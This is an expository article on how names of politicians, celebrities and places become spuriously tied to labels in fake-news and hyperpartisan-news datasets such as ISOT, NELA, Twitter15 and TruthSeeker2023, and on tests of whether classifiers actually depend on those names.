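For example, the *Daily Mail*'s report on Roy Moore's lawsuit against Sacha Baron Cohen is accurate but labeled "unreliable" because of the outlet's rating. The report also mentions Alabama, where Moore had run for the Senate, and Washington, where he filed the suit. A word count would add an occurrence of each of these names under "unreliable". However, the BBC and *The Week* ran similar reports the same day, which add occurrences of the same names under "reliable". When every outlet covers a story, the names in it appear under both labels.

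A tie develops when one group of outlets writes about someone more often than the other group does. In a dataset with equal numbers of reliable and unreliable articles, let *u* be the share of unreliable articles that name a person and *r* the share of reliable ones. The proportion of articles naming that person that have the label "unreliable" is then

*u* / (*u* + *r*)

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of articles from low-rated and high-rated outlets. If the low-rated outlets mention a duchess in 2 per cent of their articles and the high-rated outlets in 0.5 per cent, 80 per cent of the articles about her are labelled unreliable, even if every one of them is true. The names of politicians whom low-rated outlets often praise or attack become associated with the unreliable label in the same way, whether or not the ratings are political judgements.

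A single editor's preferences have more influence on a dataset when it draws on fewer outlets. In one edition of NELA, Media Bias/Fact Check rates 130 of the outlets, and 38 of those count as fake-news sites. The 38 sites supply about 37,400 articles, or nearly 1,000 each on average. If one of them ran a long campaign against a state governor, it could add hundreds of articles that contain the governor's name and are labelled fake. Verhoeven and colleagues describe the general problem that, with a small and similar set of publishers, a classifier can learn to recognise the publishers without assessing the articles.

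ISOT is an extreme case of this, because all its real articles come from one publisher, Reuters. *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias* (Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi, 2026) lists ISOT among the datasets with article-level labels, whereas Thibault and colleagues describe its labels as source-based. The second description is more accurate, since these articles are labeled real because Reuters published them.

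### Many posts about one event

Researchers who study rumours on social media often start from an event. *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (Wu and Hooi, 2022) describes the usual procedure. Researchers take a claim that a site such as Snopes has checked, search Twitter for keywords from the claim, and keep the influential posts. In two popular datasets, Twitter15 and Twitter16, every post then receives the claim's label. The keywords are mostly neutral words for people, places and objects, so the procedure ties these words to a label even though they should not indicate whether a post is true.

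The largest event in Twitter15 is the death of the actor Paul Walker. The dataset has 80 posts about it, all labelled true, and 78 of them contain "paul walker". A classifier trained on these posts can learn to treat his name as a sign that a post is true, but the name would count just as much towards labelling a false rumour about him as true.

Statistical tests do not reveal the problem if they treat each post as a separate observation. Twitter15's four labels are equally common, so a quarter of its posts are labelled "true". If the 78 posts are the only ones that name Walker, the *z* score for his name is about 15, far above Gardner and colleagues' threshold of about 5. But all 78 labels come from one verdict on one event. Any one event has a one-in-four chance of being labelled "true", so this verdict is almost no evidence that Walker's name is associated with that label. For datasets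 like this, researchers should count events rather than posts or words.

Walker's case is not unusual. In Twitter15 and Twitter16, over 70 per cent of posts belong to events with more than five posts that share keywords. Some posts are identical, so a random split can put one copy in the training data and another in the test data.

Labelling by event also produces errors. After a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in 2014, Snopes rated a claim about the crash false because the accompanying image was fabricated. The search for related posts found a tweet that linked to a genuine Reuters photograph. Because the tweet shared the keywords "Malaysian Airlines" and "photo" with the false claim, it was labelled false too. The error makes the airline's name look more strongly associated with falsehood than it is.

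Twitter15 and Twitter16 combine several older collections, which cover different events, to balance their labels. Every post that Twitter16 took from one of those collections is labelled true. The people and places named in those posts therefore appear only with the label "true", unless posts from other sources also mention them.

Wu and Hooi tested how much this matters by keeping all posts about an event on the same side of the split between training and test data. The best accuracy on Twitter16 fell from 90.2 to 44.3 per cent, where guessing among the four labels would give 25. The drop has several causes besides names, including the duplicate posts. A third dataset, PHEME, was labelled post by post. Its posts are even more concentrated in a few events, with five supplying 96 per cent of Wu and Hooi's sample, but the best accuracy fell by less, from 69.2 to 43.4 per cent. This agrees with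 their view that labelling whole events adds to the bias, although PHEME also differs from the other two datasets in its events and mix of posts.

### Searching for a name

TruthSeeker2023 applies the event-based method on a larger scale. Its makers started with about 1,400 claims that PolitiFact had rated, searched for tweets using keywords from each claim, and had crowd workers check the matches. The result was 180,000 tweets, or nearly 130 per claim on average. Thibault and colleagues counted the labels of tweets that mention three politicians:

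| Name | Tweets labelled true | Tweets labelled false | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | 44 | 10,620 | 99.6% |
| Harris | 0 | 2,584 | 100% |
| Trump | 6,229 | 3,651 | 37% |

About 49 per cent of the whole dataset is labelled false, so "trump" is a marker of truth here, while Biden's and Harris's names are almost perfect markers of falsehood. In the Covid posts that Murayama and colleagues examined, Trump's name was a strong marker of fake news. This difference reflects the claims each dataset started from much more than anything about Trump himself. At the average of 130 tweets per claim, the 2,584 tweets about Harris would come from only about 20 claims.

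A dataset can be built from a search for politicians' names without tying those names to labels. Bozarth and Budak (2020), in *Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification*, used a collection whose search terms were unrelated to the labels. For each day from December 2015 to 1 January 2017, the collectors randomly sampled 5,000 tweets containing "Trump" and 5,000 containing "Clinton", and saved the web pages that the tweets linked to. Bozarth and Budak then labelled the pages by outlet, using Media Bias/Fact Check, and were left with about 231,600 articles from 1,390 news sites, including about 31,300 articles from fake-news sites.

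Almost all of these articles are about one or both candidates, so the two names are common under both labels, which limits how informative they can be. Even a clear difference in how often fake-news sites and other sites use a name has a modest effect when both use it often. If fake-news sites named Clinton in 80 per cent of their articles and other sites did so in 60 per cent, 17 per cent of the articles naming Clinton would be fake, compared with 13.5 per cent of all articles.

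The crucial difference between the two datasets is when the labels were set. TruthSeeker2023 took its search keywords from claims that already had verdicts, so each keyword was tied to a label from the start. In the election collection, the name came first, and the label was added later from a source whose labels were not based on the name.

However, the search balances only the names in the query. The names of advisers, foreign leaders or swing states could still cluster under one label, because fake-news sites and mainstream sites may emphasise different parts of a campaign. The method also restricts the dataset to election news, so a classifier trained on it would learn little about stories that mention neither candidate.

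### Four datasets compared

If each dataset has its own accidental ties, a classifier trained on one should do badly on another. Kishi and colleagues tested this with BERT, an early and widely used transformer. They trained a separate model on each of four datasets: ISOT, FakeNewsNet, the 2019 edition of NELA and a set from a competition on the data-science website Kaggle. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for fake and real articles.

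| Trained on | Tested on Kaggle | Tested on FakeNewsNet | Tested on ISOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | 0.631 | 0.437 | 0.816 |
| FakeNewsNet | 0.462 | 0.768 | 0.482 |
| ISOT | 0.354 | 0.224 | 0.999 |
| NELA 2019 | 0.671 | 0.600 | 0.961 |

The ISOT model is nearly perfect on ISOT but performs poorly on the other two datasets. On the Kaggle articles, its accuracy of 0.548 and macro-F1 of 0.354 are what a program would get by giving every article the same label. On FakeNewsNet, its accuracy is 0.285, close to the 25 per cent of articles there that are fake, so it must have labelled almost every article fake. A model that had learned to recognise Reuters would behave like this, because it would label articles from any other outlet fake. Kishi and colleagues similarly conclude that the model mainly learned to distinguish sources.

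The datasets also differ in subject matter. Kishi and colleagues used another model to sort the articles into categories and found that Kaggle, ISOT and NELA consist mainly of politics, while FakeNewsNet is mostly entertainment. FakeNewsNet contains many stories about Brad Pitt and few about Congress. The low scores of a model trained on it may therefore reflect unfamiliar subjects in the two political test sets as well as misleading names, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

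The NELA model did best on datasets it was not trained on, probably because its training articles came from many more outlets. Kishi and colleagues also added NELA's articles, with their publisher-level labels, to the training data of the other three models. This raised macro-F1 by an average of 27 points on unfamiliar datasets and lowered it by only 0.7 on familiar ones. When each label covers more outlets, the names that appear often in any one outlet matter less. But the NELA model's score of 0.961 on ISOT is weaker evidence that it can tell true news from false than it seems, because ISOT's labels also depend on the publisher, and a model trained on NELA's labels learns to recognise publishers.

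Despite the dataset's size and variety, the NELA model's score dropped from 0.787 on the 2019 edition to 0.613 on the 2020 edition, which has the same kind of labels. New names in the news may have contributed, but the number of outlets also rose from 261 to 519, and the share of fake articles from 22 to 52 per cent.

### Datasets built to weaken the ties

One remedy is to match the two labels by subject, so that the same names appear under both. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues did this in their crowd-written set and in their celebrity set, which pairs true and false web articles on the same topic. In Thibault and colleagues' 40-word test, the score was 45.7 on the crowd-written set, no better than guessing, but 64.0 on the celebrity set, where names such as Kate Middleton's were still strongly associated with the fake label. Two separate articles on the same topic can mention a person very different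 numbers of times, whereas the rewritten stories in the crowd-written set mostly keep the names of the originals.

FA-KES, a set of 804 English-language articles about the Syrian war, holds the subject constant in a different way. Its makers selected attacks with many casualties from the records of the Violations Documentation Center, a group that documents the conflict. They then collected reports on those attacks from outlets on several sides and checked the details against the records. Many of the fake articles report a real attack but get the date, place or weapon wrong.

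In such a dataset, the name of a town should be equally common under both labels, even though the truth of a particular article can depend on which town it names. A classifier that only counts words can't tell whether the article names the right one. Wang's classifier scored 51.3 per cent on FA-KES, compared with 98.9 per cent on ISOT, and Thibault and colleagues' 40-word test gave 51.5 per cent. We would expect such low scores from a dataset without shortcuts, but they don't prove that the labels are good, since random labels would give the same result.

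Matching by hand works only for small datasets. Verhoeven and colleagues tried to reduce shortcuts in a large one, *misinfo-general*. They started with 7.2 million articles from six editions of NELA, covering 2017 to 2022. They found many errors in the original attributions, so they reassigned the articles to 488 publishers and took new labels from Media Bias/Fact Check. They removed about 1.5 million duplicates along with damaged texts, and replaced web addresses, Twitter references and outlets' mentions of themselves with neutral tokens. The final dataset has 4.2 million articles.

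The researchers also prepared data splits that hold back whole publishers, topics or years for testing, including one that holds back every article about Covid. If a classifier relies on names from its training articles, many of those names will be missing from the test articles or used differently there.

This cleaning addresses several of ISOT's faults, and Verhoeven and colleagues report that it made publishers hard to identify from the text. But the articles still contain bylines and requests for donations that are specific to one outlet. The masking covers private details and outlets' references to themselves, but not the names of politicians and places in the news. Because each article still takes its label from its publisher, the name of a politician whom low-rated outlets mention more often than others do remains a marker of unreliable news.

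## Whether classifiers depend on the names

Names make a fake-news classifier less reliable only if they lead it to mislabel new articles. The argument that they do has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In the training articles, a name occurs mostly under one label.
2. The classifier relies on the name when it labels an article.
3. In new articles, the name no longer goes with that label.
4. The classifier therefore mislabels new articles because of the name.

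Word counts show that many names are tied to one label, but they don't show whether a classifier uses those names or whether the tie fails in new articles. The tie does no harm if the classifier ignores the name, and using it improves accuracy if it persists in new articles. For the conclusion to hold, the name must also have enough weight to decide the output. In the invented sentence about Trump and the governors, his name pushed the total towards fake, but "washington" and "tuesday" outweighed it and the output was "real".

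Researchers have inspected trained classifiers, deleted words from them and tested them on unfamiliar topics, dates and outlets. Most of these tests change much more than the names.

### Which words move a verdict

*Exploring the Generalisability of Fake News Detection Models* (Hoy and Koulouri, 2022) examined which words influence a classifier's verdicts on individual articles. Hoy and Koulouri trained a logistic regression on each of three collections of political news, then applied LIME to 100 unseen articles from each. LIME runs the classifier on many copies of an article, each with random words removed, and uses the outputs to estimate how far each word pushed the verdict towards fake or real.

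On ISOT, whose real news comes from Reuters, the classifier relied on names and places. Among the words that pushed most strongly towards real, "Reuters" appeared most often (52 times), followed by "Washington" (19). "Trump" led the words that pushed towards fake (32), which also included "Obama" (11) and "Hillary" (9). However, "Trumps", probably "Trump's" without its apostrophe, appeared 11 times on the real side, so the direction depended on the form of the name.

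The directions also differed between collections. "Obama" pushed towards real in a collection called Fake or Real. "Clinton" and "Hillary" pushed towards real in a third collection, from a Kaggle competition, although "Hillary" pushed towards fake in the other two. Hoy and Koulouri suggest that this reversal may explain why classifiers trained on the Kaggle articles had an average accuracy of only 0.36 elsewhere.

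This reversal is doubtful. An accuracy of 0.36 is well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the words that supposedly pointed to fake news in the Kaggle articles include "Mr", "Ms" and "York", which suggest the *New York Times*. If the researchers mixed up the two Kaggle labels, that would explain both results, and it would mean that Clinton's name pointed towards fake news there too. The change in the effect of Obama's name between ISOT and Fake or Real doesn't depend on the Kaggle labels, so it is better evidence that a name's effect can reverse from one dataset to another.

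Flores and Hao (2022) got a different result when they fine-tuned BERT, a transformer, on the same Kaggle competition data. In *An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models*, they estimated each word's contribution from how sensitive the output was to that word. The most extreme contributions came from rare words, including names that occur only once or twice in the data, such as "Sanford" and "Gore". The contributions of "Trump", "Hillary" and "Obama" averaged close to zero. Flores and Hao think this is because many publications use the famous names, so none of those names is consistently associated with one slant.

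An average could also be near zero because a name pushes some articles towards fake and others towards real. Either way, a list of names ranked by LMI is a poor guide to what this transformer used. LMI favours frequent names, but the names with the largest effects here were rare, so each could affect only a few articles.

### Deleting the strongest words

The most thorough tests on a single dataset are in Verma's audit of ISOT. Verma kept a simple classifier fixed and changed the data, so that any change in the score would reflect the data. These are the results for logistic regression on a random split:

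| What the classifier learned from | F1 |
|---|---|
| Category field only, without the article | 1.000 |
| Headline and text, uncleaned | 0.9935 |
| Duplicates removed | 0.9865 |
| Datelines and agency name removed | 0.9886 |
| Both clean-ups | 0.9814 |
| Both clean-ups, without the 100 strongest words | 0.9600 |
| Both clean-ups, without the 1,000 strongest words | 0.9263 |
| Both clean-ups, headline only | 0.9265 |
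| Both clean-ups, 543 training articles | 0.9334 |

The category alone reveals the label, so a study that leaves this field in its data can't show what a classifier learns from the text. The duplicates also inflated the score, because without a clean-up, 19 per cent of the test articles were exact copies of articles in the training data.

Removing the duplicates, the datelines and every mention of Reuters lowered the score by only 1.2 points. Verma then ranked single words by the size of their weights, regardless of which label they pointed to, and removed the strongest from the vocabulary, along with every word pair containing them. The thousand strongest included "washington", "said", "video", "getty" and the weekday names. With those thousand words and their pairs removed, F1 was still 0.926.

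Verma concludes that the shortcut is a register (a way of writing that belongs to a particular setting) rather than a token (a single word or piece of a word). Reuters reports attribute statements to sources and name the day, while the fake articles carry image credits and invitations to watch a video. These habits affect so many words that deleting some of the words leaves plenty of others.

Deleting the strongest words did not lower the score, so names like "Washington" are not necessary for a high score on ISOT. The result for 543 training articles supports this. Most politicians appear in only a handful of those articles, too few for a classifier to learn a reliable association, whereas "said" and "image" occur often enough.

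But the original classifier may have used names. A classifier trained without "washington" can give more weight to other words that distinguish Reuters from websites, so the deletion shows only that the name is replaceable. Hoy and Koulouri's results suggest that the name affects verdicts when it is available. Verma also deleted more than names, and left many less prominent names in the vocabulary. The audit rules out a few famous names as the explanation for ISOT's near-perfect scores, but names as a group could still contribute.

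### New topics and later dates

To find out whether this way of classifying works on other articles, Verma tested the best of the linear classifiers and DistilBERT, a small transformer, under four conditions. The main measure was average precision. To calculate it, a program ranks the test articles from most to least likely to be fake. For each fake article, it calculates the share of articles up to and including it that are fake, then averages these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1.

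| Test articles | Share fake | Average precision, linear | Average precision, DistilBERT | AUC, linear | AUC, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISOT, random split | 46% | 0.9995 | 1.0000 | 0.9995 | 1.0000 |
| ISOT, new topics | 12% | 0.9475 | 0.8711 | 0.9872 | 0.9654 |
| ISOT, later dates | 11% | 0.9964 | 0.9999 | 0.9993 | 1.0000 |
| LIAR | 44% | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

In the topic test, the real articles were about US politics in training and world news in testing. The fake articles also came from different categories in training and testing. At the usual cut-off, the linear classifier flagged about 5.5 per cent of the real articles as fake, up from 0.6 per cent on the random split. DistilBERT flagged about three quarters of them, and its F1 fell from 0.9993 to 0.26.

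DistilBERT's results on the training topics did not predict this. Its F1 on held-out articles from those topics was 0.9995. Verma repeated the test from five random starting points, and DistilBERT's average precision was below the linear classifier's every time. DistilBERT, the more powerful model, had learned the differences between the two halves of ISOT more precisely, and its performance fell more when those differences changed.

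Average precision depends on the share of fake articles in a test set, so Verma is mistaken in describing it as unaffected by the smaller share in the new test. A random ranking would score about 0.46 on the first test set and 0.12 on the second, so part of the linear classifier's 5.2-point fall may come from the change in proportions. The date test is a better comparison because its share of fake articles is almost the same as the topic test's. The linear classifier's scores on those two tests differ by 4.9 points, so most of the fall appears not to come from the change in proportions.

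Many of the names change between US politics and world news, so a classifier that relied on names would be expected to fail in this way. But the categories also differ in subject, website section and time of collection, as Verma acknowledges, and any of these differences could explain the failure.

The near-chance results on LIAR are more informative about whether the ties between names and labels carry over from ISOT. Each of LIAR's 1,267 test statements shares at least one word with ISOT's vocabulary. If the classifiers had learned a generally valid link between certain politicians and falsehood from ISOT, it should have helped them rank statements about the same people. It evidently did not help much, even allowing for how short the statements are.

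Splitting the articles by date barely reduced performance. Verma trained on the earliest 70 per cent and tested on the latest 20 per cent. Since the names in the news change over time, this might seem to show that their associations with the labels are stable, or that outdated associations do no harm.

Neither conclusion follows, because the real test articles still came from Reuters and the fake ones from the same group of websites, so the two registers remained as easy to tell apart as before. A classifier that recognises the register can label a late article correctly even if several names have become associated with the opposite label. The test also covered a short period, because Verma restricted it to dates on which both labels occur, mostly in 2016 and 2017, when the same politicians dominated the news. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues found reversals on Weibo by comparing eight earlier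 years with 2018.

Dates are another problem in ISOT, because a classifier that Thibault and colleagues trained on article dates alone predicted the labels far better than chance. Fake articles are much more common early in the collection than late, which is why their share dropped to 11 per cent in Verma's date test.

Earlier studies of other datasets disagree about the effect of time. In 2021, Zhou and colleagues trained a transformer on articles from 2018 and tested it on each month of 2019, but found no clear decline. In 2020, Bozarth and Budak found that two classifiers that represent the words of an article did worse on later articles than on a random split. A third, which used only features of style and tone, did not do worse. Its AUC was 0.82 on later articles and 0.80 on a random split of their election collection. These results are consistent with vocabulary, including names, becoming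 outdated faster than style.

### New outlets

A source-disjoint split puts all of an outlet's articles in either the training data or the test data, so the classifier can't score well by recognising outlets it already knows, as it can with a date split. Zhou and colleagues ran this test on NELA, a collection that labels articles by publisher, and added a second experiment to find out what the classifiers had learned. They used equal numbers of articles with each label, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

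| Classifier | Random split | New outlets | Random split, shuffled outlet labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, headline | 77.45% | 67.18% | 66.29% |
| RoBERTa, headline | 85.22% | 70.40% | 74.37% |
| RoBERTa, headline and article | 96.94% | 80.36% | 95.04% |

RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, lost an average of more than 16 points on new outlets when given the full text. Its scores across the five splits ranged from below 60 per cent to above 90, with a standard deviation of about 12 points. It did best on outlets that resembled training outlets with the same label.

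For the last column, the researchers shuffled the labels among the outlets, so that "unreliable" marked only an arbitrary group of outlets. A model can predict such a label only by recognising the outlet. RoBERTa still got 95 per cent right, nearly as many as with the true labels, so its score on the random split is not evidence that it had learned anything about reliability.

Classifiers may recognise an outlet partly by the names it mentions. If a website writes about one governor every day, the governor's name identifies the website. RoBERTa predicted 74 per cent of the shuffled labels from headlines alone, which suggests that names play a part, because headlines often name someone but have little room for bylines or donation requests. But headlines also have a house style, with characteristic phrases and use of capital letters, and this experiment can't separate the effect of that style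 from the effect of the names.

Zhou and colleagues compared the headlines that RoBERTa classified correctly with those it got wrong. The words linked to correct predictions were often about sport, while those linked to errors were mostly about politics, so the errors are concentrated where politicians' names are common. The names might have pushed the classifier towards the wrong label, or they might not have helped it choose, since reliable and unreliable outlets cover the same politicians.

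Bozarth and Budak tried to stop classifiers from recognising outlets by deleting about 4,100 words and phrases that represent the outlets' names. On NELA, a classifier based on single words and word pairs still had an AUC of 0.97 on a random split but only 0.72 on new outlets. They suggest that other words still identified the publisher, such as the "Mr." that the *New York Times* puts before the president's name. In their election collection, the AUC of the classifier based on style and tone fell only from 0.80 to 0.73. The comparison is loose because the two results come from different collections, but it is consistent with Verma's finding that deleting an outlet's name removes only the most obvious of the traces it leaves throughout its text.

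Wu and Hooi's split by event comes closer to testing whether classifiers depend on names. It keeps all the posts about Paul Walker's death on the same side of the split, so a classifier that has learned to associate his name with true posts gains nothing from it in testing. On Twitter15, which contains those posts, the best accuracy fell from 89.2 to 42.8 per cent, though duplicate posts again account for part of the loss.

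### Training on a misleading topic

In all of these tests, researchers could only use the ties already in the data. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, deliberately created a tie and then reversed it. They used a program to sort the items of 16 datasets into eight topics, then put sport, entertainment, business and health in one group and lifestyle, science, politics and crime in another.

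In the training data, every item about sport was real and every item about politics was fake. The test data had the opposite combination, so a classifier that judged items only by topic would get every test item wrong. For comparison, the researchers trained the same classifier on a random sample of the same size. The classifier consisted of a transformer called DeBERTa, which they left unchanged, and a small network that they trained on its output.

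These are seven of the 16 results. The last column is the change as a percentage of the accuracy with random training data.

| Dataset | Test items | Accuracy, random training data | Accuracy, misleading topics | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianchi | 57 | 80.7% | 35.1% | −57% |
| Twitter15 | 23 | 73.9% | 47.8% | −35% |
| RumourEval | 11 | 81.8% | 63.6% | −22% |
| GossipCop | 34 | 88.2% | 85.3% | −3% |
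| AntiVax | 16 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Celebrity | 19 | 63.2% | 78.9% | +25% |
| Streaming-Misinfo | 45 | 48.9% | 71.1% | +45% |

The losses range from none to 57 per cent, and the misleading training data improved accuracy on two datasets. But the test sets have only 11 to 77 items, so the 22 per cent loss on RumourEval amounts to two items and the 25 per cent gain on the celebrity stories amounts to three items. Wan and colleagues ran each test five times and reported only the best result, which makes the typical performance hard to judge.

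The Tianchi result is more than noise, since the classifier got 26 fewer of the 57 items right and did worse than guessing. It must have used the topic or something associated with it, which could include names. On GossipCop and AntiVax, the topic predicted the label equally well in training, but the classifier evidently found other cues that worked on both sides of the split. An association between topic and label in the training data is therefore not enough to make a classifier depend on the topic. This matters for names because the associations in real datasets are usually much weaker than the perfect one in this experiment.

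### The name-swap test

A name-swap test changes only the name in a text and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. Suppose a reliable outlet publishes this invented article:

"Biden told a crowd in Denver on Thursday that Congress should pay for bridge repairs. The speech lasted 20 minutes."

A researcher replaces "Biden" with other names and runs each version through the same trained classifier. With invented scores, the results might be:

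| Name in the article | Probability of fake | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Biden (original) | 0.46 | Real |
| Trump | 0.58 | Fake |
| Romney | 0.39 | Real |
| Pruett (an invented politician) | 0.43 | Real |

Replacing Biden's name with Trump's raises the probability by 0.12 and changes the verdict. The place, day, length and style are the same in every version, so the name must have caused the difference. The invented politician provides a baseline because the training articles don't mention him. Over that baseline, Biden's name adds 0.03 and Trump's adds 0.15.

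A name-swap test isolates the name and leaves the classifier unchanged, so the result shows what the classifier has already learned. A source-disjoint split can't isolate the name because it changes names and house style together. Verma's deletion test also changed many kinds of words at once, and the classifier could learn to use other words instead.

If a classifier calls a story about a speech "fake" when it names Trump instead of Biden, that is an error caused by Trump's name, provided the labels come from the publisher. But if the labels record whether a story is true, "fake" may be correct, because Biden may have given the speech when Trump did not.

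One article is not enough, since the effect of a name depends on the text around it. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, proposed measures for a whole collection. If *f*(*x*) is the score of a text *x* and *f*(*x*ₙ) its score after the insertion of name *n*, then the sensitivity to that name is

average over all texts of [*f*(*x*ₙ) − *f*(*x*)]

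This shows whether a name generally raises or lowers the score, but shifts in opposite directions cancel out. A second measure, the score range, avoids this cancellation. It is the difference between the highest and lowest scores a text gets across all the names, averaged over the texts. In the invented example, the range is 0.58 − 0.39 = 0.19.

A third measure, label distance, is the fraction of texts flagged before or after the swap that were not flagged both times. If a classifier flags 100 articles before the swap and 110 after it, with 90 in common, it has flagged 120 different articles, 30 of them only once, so the distance is 30/120 = 0.25.

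Prabhakaran and colleagues applied these measures to two classifiers of online comments, one for toxicity and one for positive or negative sentiment. They took 1,000 comments from each of four collections and replaced a pronoun in each comment with the names of controversial public figures. On average, a comment's toxicity score varied by just over 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the name. The label distance for toxicity ranged from 0.10 to 0.40, depending on the cut-off.

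Names had more effect on comments with low toxicity scores, which contained fewer other signals. If news classifiers behave similarly, a name should matter less in a full ISOT article, whose style already identifies the source, than in a short headline. But neither of these classifiers was trained to detect fake news, so we can't assume the effect would be the same size in one that was.

The method assumes that the name should not matter, but Prabhakaran and colleagues give an exception: "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get different sentiment scores. News articles also often contain details that fit only one person. If Romney's name replaces Clinton's in an article about a former first lady, a transformer's output may change because of the contradiction rather than the name. Swapping in several names, including invented ones, and averaging over many articles reduces this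 problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Few published results cover trained fake-news classifiers. The closest come from Flores and Hao, who tested two BERT classifiers by replacing the names of Democrats with those of randomly chosen Republicans, and the reverse. For example, "John Kerry rejects suggestions of U.S. involvement in Turkey coup" became a statement about Sarah Sanders. For comparison, they separately tested the effect of inserting or removing "not".

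| Training data | Accuracy | Verdicts changed by name swap | Average rise in probability of fake | Verdicts changed by "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR, two labels | 57.5% | 20.0% | 0.052 | 15.5% |
| Kaggle competition | 98.8% | 4.0% | 0.014 | 0.3% |

Flores and Hao changed names in true statements to make every statement false, so a classifier that could identify false claims about who had done what should have switched its verdict to "fake" every time. Both classifiers failed this test, which also showed that the name alone seldom decided the verdict. In the Kaggle classifier, which was highly accurate on its own dataset, 96 per cent of the verdicts stayed the same after the name changed.

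The LIAR classifier changed more of its verdicts, 20 per cent, but it was barely more accurate than calling every statement real, which is right about 56 per cent of the time. Many of its verdicts were probably close to the cut-off, where any small change to the text can change them. Adding or removing "not" changed nearly as many.

These results count against the idea that politicians' names generally determine such classifiers' decisions, although they come from only two models and two datasets. They also combine all the names into one figure, so a strong effect of Trump's name could disappear in an average over many lesser-known politicians, and shifts towards "real" could cancel shifts towards "fake". No published test appears to have measured the effect of each name separately in a trained fake-news classifier.

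## Names and places as signs of partisanship rather than fabrication

A website that reports every mistake by one senator and none by anyone else is partisan, even if all its stories are true. Editors express their politics partly through what they choose to cover. So if a classifier is trained to detect partisanship rather than falsehood, the names in a story may be legitimate evidence and not just a shortcut.

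Media researchers already use names in this way. *Computational Assessment of Hyperpartisanship in News Titles* (Lyu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) treats the quantity of coverage as a possible form of bias. To measure how visible each party was, *Cross-National Evidence of Disproportionate Media Visibility for the Radical Right* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract the politicians and parties mentioned in headlines. Visibility reflects what editors chose to publish, but it isn't the same as support, because much of the coverage may be hostile.

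### Judging an outlet and judging an article

A name reveals much more about an outlet than about a single article. Suppose right-wing sites name Hillary Clinton in 40 per cent of their articles and mainstream sites in 20 per cent. One article that names her doubles the odds that it came from a right-wing site, which is weak evidence. But if 40 of a site's 100 articles name her, the odds that the site is right-wing rise by a factor of

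(0.4/0.2)⁴⁰ × (0.6/0.8)⁶⁰ ≈ 35,000

This calculation exaggerates the evidence because it treats the articles as independent, when one scandal can produce dozens of stories. Still, a hundred articles can reveal a pattern of coverage that one article can't.

A right-wing site that covers Clinton constantly might publish the neutral sentence "Clinton will speak about student loans in Cleveland on Monday." A program that rates outlets can reasonably count it as one more story about her, but a program that rates articles would be wrong to call it partisan because of her name.

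Another site writes, "The people who run our cities would rather protect criminals than families." This is clearly partisan but names no person or place, so a classifier that relied on names would miss it.

These verdicts depend on the definition of partisanship. Kiesel, Mestre and colleagues (2019), in *SemEval-2019 Task 4*, call an article hyperpartisan if it ignores opposing views or attacks them fiercely. *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (2025) gives language models similar criteria, including tone, the range of viewpoints and whether the article aims to inform or persuade. By these standards, the announcement of Clinton's speech is neutral and the sentence about cities is hyperpartisan.

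Lyu and colleagues also count headlines as partisan if they describe a confrontation between opposing parties, since such headlines may make readers think politics is more polarised. "Trump and Clinton clash over taxes" would probably qualify, although it takes no side. Under this definition, two rivals' names in one headline are good evidence for the partisan label.

### Style against subject matter

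If names help a classifier detect partisan news, an article's topic should be at least as useful as its style. Potthast and colleagues compared the two on their collection of 1,627 articles from September 2016. Of these, 826 came from ABC News, CNN and Politico, 256 from three left-wing sites and 545 from three right-wing ones. They labeled each article according to its publisher's politics.

The researchers trained two versions of a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. The style version used function words, parts of speech, sequences of up to three characters, readability scores, paragraph lengths, and the shares of quoted words and external links. The topic version used ordinary word counts, which include names. They tested both on publishers that were not in the training data.

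The style version correctly distinguished hyperpartisan articles from mainstream ones 75 per cent of the time, and the topic version 71 per cent. Calling every article mainstream would have been right 51 per cent of the time. The four-point difference between the versions is small for a test with only nine publishers. The style version wrongly flagged 38 per cent of mainstream articles as hyperpartisan, and the topic version 40 per cent.

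A second experiment gives clearer evidence about subject matter. Potthast and colleagues left one political side out of the training data and checked how many of its articles the classifier still recognised as hyperpartisan:

| Hyperpartisan articles in training | Articles tested | Recognised by style | Recognised by topic words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-wing only | Left-wing | 74% | 68% |
| Left-wing only | Right-wing | 66% | 48% |
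| Both | Left-wing | 90% | 79% |
| Both | Right-wing | 89% | 85% |

A classifier that had learned the vocabulary of left-wing sites missed more than half of the right-wing articles. This makes sense if the two sides write about different people and issues in a similar style. A classifier using topic words was 64 per cent accurate at sorting articles into left, right and mainstream, compared with 60 per cent for one using style. Style helps to identify partisan articles, and subject matter helps to tell left from right.

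Sánchez-Junquera, Rosso and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Bias in News*, used the same collection and the same three labels, after removing duplicates and faulty texts, which left 1,555 articles. They replaced some of the words with asterisks before training. To keep content, they masked the 500 most common English words. To keep style, they masked everything else. The two versions of an invented sentence would look like this:

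| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Trump hauled governors to Washington on Tuesday |
| Content kept | Trump hauled governors * Washington * Tuesday |
| Style kept | * * * to * on * |

The method sorts words by frequency, so it sometimes misplaces a name. In one of the paper's examples, the surname of a man called Christopher Few counts as style because "few" is a common word. These are the results for the best of the three classifiers they tried, a support vector machine:

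| Text | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | 77% | 0.70 |
| Content words | 74% | 0.66 |
| Style words | 66% | 0.57 |

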